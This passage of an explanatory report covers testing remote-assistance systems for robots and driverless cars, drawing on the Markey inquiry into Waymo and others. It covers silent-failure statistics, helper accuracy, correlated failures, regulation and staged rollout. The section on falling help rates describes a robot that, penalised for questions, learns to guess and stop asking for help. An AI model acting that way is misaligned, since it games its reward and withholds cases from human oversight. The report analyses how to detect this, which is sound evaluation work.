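Counting the answers that agents give would avoid that objection, but the published figures allow only a rough upper limit. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour. If 70 agents worked without a pause and took 30 seconds per answer, they could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. The true rate could be anywhere between that and almost zero. A regulator would need the actual rate, and preferably its peaks, to judge whether the company has enough staff.

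The inquiry focused more on *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Average one-way latency ranged from 100–140 milliseconds at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, to 300 milliseconds from car to agent at Motional. Waymo's figures were 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much latency is safe for remote advice.

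An extra tenth of a second of latency matters little when a stopped car is waiting for advice. The remote helper takes longer than that to read and think, and a queue can add minutes. Companies could therefore reduce latency without shortening the delays that people on the street notice.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using overseas agents who hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. It is reasonable to require agents who answer questions about school buses to know local traffic rules. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving every job to the US would not be enough to prevent such errors.

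Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Shift length could affect how often staff give wrong answers, but none of the companies gave Markey an error rate that would allow a comparison.

Markey had asked for details of every crash, near miss or disengagement in which remote help played a part. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, and May Mobility and Zoox referred him to the crash reports they file with NHTSA. The wrong answer in Austin didn't cause a crash, and most others probably don't either, so crash reports are a poor way to find them.

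In March, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, although some requirements and voluntary guidance existed. Zoox told Markey that it follows California's training rules for remote staff, and that its federal exemption includes conditions on training and reporting. An industry group published a best-practice guide in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against that guide. The audit examined training and procedures, but Waymo's summary doesn't include how often agents answered correctly.

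Along with the findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications and for latency, and would require companies to report on their remote operations.

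## Testing whether the system can be relied on

The robot's success rate is not enough to decide whether to approve a deployment. In Austin, a person gave the wrong answer to a good question from the car, so whoever approves the deployment has to test the helpers and the connection as well as the robot. They should also write down the pass marks before seeing any results.

### Silent failures

The robot's records can't be used to count these failures, because the robot didn't flag them. A person or a separate sensor has to check how each task ended.

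If the checks find no silent failures in 300 tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For any test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. A single silent failure in the 300 tasks would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the checks detect only 80% of silent failures, the limit after finding none is 1.25%.

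The calculation requires 300 independent tasks. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, notes that jobs within a run depend on the state left by earlier jobs. Treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is, so the benchmark recommends counting runs or correcting for the dependence. If the 300 tasks were 30 runs of ten jobs each, a cautious approver would count 30 clean runs, which shows only that fewer than about 10% of runs contain a silent failure. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects, not attempts, when testing a robot on unfamiliar objects.

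A company can also pass by trying often enough. A robot with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean test, but if the company submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The approver should ask for the results of every attempt.

Simulation can replace some physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to compute valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one method that pairs real and simulated trials needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the two sets of results agree closely, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

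### Coverage in each kind of situation

A robot's prediction sets might contain the right option in 95% of common cases but only 45% of the rarest tenth of cases. Its average coverage would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so it would meet a 90% target while failing in more than half of the rare cases. If those cases became twice as common, perhaps because an elderly relative moved in, average coverage would drop to 85% even though the robot was the same.

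If rare cases make up a tenth of tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks would include only about 30 of them. If the robot covered 14 of those, its true coverage rate for rare cases could be anywhere from 30% to 64%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task to draw conclusions about a single task, which narrows the range to about ten percentage points either side of the measured rate. Engineers therefore have to stage the rare situations, and at 100 trials each, testing ten kinds of situation would take 1,000 trials.

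Robotics research often omits the statistics needed to judge how reliable its results are. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, which compares policies across seven institutions in thousands of trials, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

The approver should choose the categories based on how often they occur and how much harm a mistake in them could do. In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called a car's inability to respond to them a functional insufficiency.

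### Why a falling help rate is ambiguous

If the rate at which a robot asks for help falls from 20% to 10% over a few months, the robot may have improved, become overconfident, or learned that asking brings no reply. When training penalises each question and helpers often don't answer, the robot scores better by guessing. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety.

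To tell these apart, engineers need a fixed set of test tasks, so that an easier mix of work can't explain the change. They first switch off the robot's ability to ask and count the tasks it fails by itself, in simulation or where failures do no harm. Then they let it ask again. These invented figures are for 1,000 tasks, and assume that help always works:

| | Before | Robot improved | Robot became overconfident | Robot gave up asking |
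|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which it asks | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks it would fail without help | 150 | 70 | 150 | 150 |
| Silent failures | 30 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Average confidence before a silent failure | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The help rate is the same whether a robot has improved, become overconfident, or stopped asking for help even when it is unsure. Silent failures, in which the robot fails without having asked for help, become less common only if it has improved. If they haven't become less common, the robot's confidence when it fails distinguishes the other two cases, since it is high in an overconfident robot and low in one that has stopped asking.

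Some robots learn when to ask for help without computing a separate confidence estimate. If such a robot starts asking less often, engineers can check whether people had already begun replying less often. They can also answer every question promptly for a few weeks while the robot continues to learn. If the rate of questions recovers, missing replies probably caused the decline.

A company can also deliberately make its robots ask for help less often, as Waymo plans to do by having its cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The approver then needs to know how many times the cars failed at those junctions without asking for help.

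### Testing the people who answer

The company can measure helpers' accuracy by mixing questions with known answers into their ordinary work. These questions should come from real past cases so that helpers can't recognise them as tests.

Suppose helpers get 6 of 200 such questions wrong, an error rate of 3%. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot success rates, gives the range of true rates that fits this result:

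(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With r = 0.03 and n = 200, the range is roughly 1% to 6%. An approver who can accept at most 4% doesn't yet have enough evidence.

The average error rate can hide a higher rate on hard questions, just as average coverage can hide poor coverage of hard cases. If all six errors came from the 40 hardest questions, the error rate on those is 15%, with a range of 7% to 29%. Robots tend to ask about hard cases, so that rate may be more realistic. The company should also count wrong approvals separately from needless refusals, and check whether one person made most of the errors. If many people got the same question wrong, its wording is the more likely cause.

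Average response times are also misleading. If 95 of 100 answers take 10 seconds and the other five take 5 minutes, the average is under 25 seconds. An approver should ask for the slowest 1% of response times in the busiest hour and compare them with how long the robot can safely wait. Each time should be measured from when the camera takes the picture to when the robot acts on the answer, since the scene may change in between.

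Testing a system against its busiest hour on record may not be demanding enough. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should require some sort of proof that a company's cars would cope with an earthquake. Engineers can simulate hundreds of robots asking for help at once and measure the queue.

Finally, they should disconnect the helpers without warning. The robot needs a *safe default*, an action it can complete with no answer and no network, such as setting a pan down on a cold surface. The robot must never treat silence as permission, and it should discard any answer that arrives after it has begun the default.

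The safe action changes during a task, so engineers should cut the connection in every phase of it. If they run 300 such trials, split evenly across five phases, and see no unsafe ending, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe endings is 1% overall but 5% for each phase, because each had only 60 trials.

### Old tasks after each update

An update can break a task that worked before, so engineers should run the old and new versions on the same set-ups and compare the results for each one. Suppose the old version completes 92 of 100 set-ups and the new one completes 85. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference could be luck. The evidence is stronger if the new version failed eight set-ups that the old one completed, and completed only one that the old one failed. A split at least that lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time if the update made no difference.

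The approver should also review each of the eight failures. They might accept a dropped sponge in exchange for better folding, but not a dropped knife. The test set should also include saved cases in which the robot previously asked for help when it should have.

### When the robot and the helper fail together

Suppose a robot misreads 5% of scenes, and a helper checking each scene also misreads 5%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. A company that tested them separately might put that figure in its application.

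But the helper often sees through the robot's cameras. If low sun blinds the cameras in a tenth of the scenes, the results could look like this:

| Scenes | Robot wrong | Helper wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with glare | 400 | 300 | 120 |
| 9,000 without glare | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 122 |

The robot and the helper are each still wrong 5% of the time, but they are wrong together almost five times as often as we would expect from testing them separately. This estimate assumes that their errors are independent within the glare scenes. If the robot also fails in every glare scene where the helper fails, the number of shared errors rises to 302. And if glare doesn't lower the robot's confidence, the robot won't ask for help, so the helper can't catch the mistake.

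An approver should therefore require tests of the robot and its helpers working together, in conditions that make both more likely to fail. In this example, testing 24 staged scenes with glare would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. Reaching the same chance with randomly chosen scenes would take about 245.

A second camera at a different angle, a touch sensor or a person in the room would help more than extra helpers looking at the same washed-out picture, which would add little. If one of these cut the helper's error rate in glare to 2.2%, the rate without glare, joint failures would drop from 122 to about 11.

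### What standards and regulators require

The most developed rules are for driverless vehicles, and they increasingly rely on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. A safety case for a kitchen robot might include the claim that the robot never acts unsafely when its question goes unanswered. The evidence would be the trials with the helpers disconnected, along with an argument that those trials represent what happens in a home.

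UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the case must show that analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests are together adequate, both for the initial vehicle and for each software update. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that developers need not show the technical contents of the case to anyone outside the company. An assessment report states how far the developer met the standard but leaves out the contents of the safety case, so an approver should ask to read the case itself.

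On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They require a safety management system, a safety case, virtual, track and road testing, and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

Remote help is the main gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a submission that found 19 references to "remote" in the draft UN regulation but only one defined term, "remote termination". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group listed remote assistance among the items its original text had not addressed. In October 2026, a UK paper raised the possibility of new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The group's deadline for draft amendments is January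 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs lists both documents).

The guidance also gives little statistical detail. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how much testing of a car's fallback response is "sufficient", and removed the references to sample-size methods. A separate proposal does encourage manufacturers to justify how many people they include in their tests.

In the United States, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary evaluation programme, AV STEP, on 25 June 2026 (Venable's *The On-Ramp*, 2026). The agency is now updating its guidance for the first time since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics, and is funding a three-year project towards the first performance standards (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Comments on the guidance are open until July 2027.

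California has gone further. Its rules require training and qualifications for remote staff and reports of immobilised vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles.

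Test miles without a silent failure are weak evidence about rare mistakes. If a company drove 50,000 miles without one, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, would be one per 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's, which covers about 4 million miles a week, could have about 240 silent failures a week.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, published in August 2026, gives industry guidance on training and assessing the remote staff who help automated vehicles. Training doesn't establish how often staff answer correctly, so an approver would still want their results on the test questions.

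### Staged release and rollback

A company can release the robot in stages to limit the harm from problems its tests missed. California, for example, requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to test with a safety driver before they test without one (Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*).

Testers can use the earlier results to judge how big the next stage can safely be. After 300 clean tasks, the silent-failure rate could still be close to 1%, so a stage of 3,000 tasks might include about 30 silent failures. That may be acceptable for sorting laundry but not for handing out medicine. If the 3,000 tasks are also clean, and people checked all of them, the upper limit on the rate falls to 0.1%. If people checked only a random 300 of them, the limit is still 1%, however many robots are in use.

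The company should decide in advance what will make it suspend service. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for this when its cars are known to be breaking road rules. He notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate during school-bus hours, and that Waymo refused. A suspension can also cover only part of the service. California's regulator can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it operates in, and Waymo suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, as Transport Topics (2026) reports.

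Koopman also counts two failed fixes for the school-bus problem and asks how anyone can know that the next one works. Part of the answer is to wait long enough. If a fleet averaged one incident every two weeks before a fix, it would still go two weeks without one 37% of the time even if the fix did nothing. Six weeks without an incident would happen by luck only 5% of the time. The fleet must also encounter as many school buses in those weeks as before, so summer holidays don't count.

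While engineers work on a fix, they can *roll back* the robot to the previous version. They need to restore both the old policy and the threshold calibrated for it. They also have to remove any wrong answers the robot has stored since the update, or the old version will act on them too.

Rolling back an update doesn't help if the problem comes from a change in the household or a careless helper. It can also undo repairs that came in the same update, so engineers should rerun the tests on the restored version. An offline robot won't receive the rollback, so it should refuse the affected tasks if it hasn't checked for a recall within a set time.
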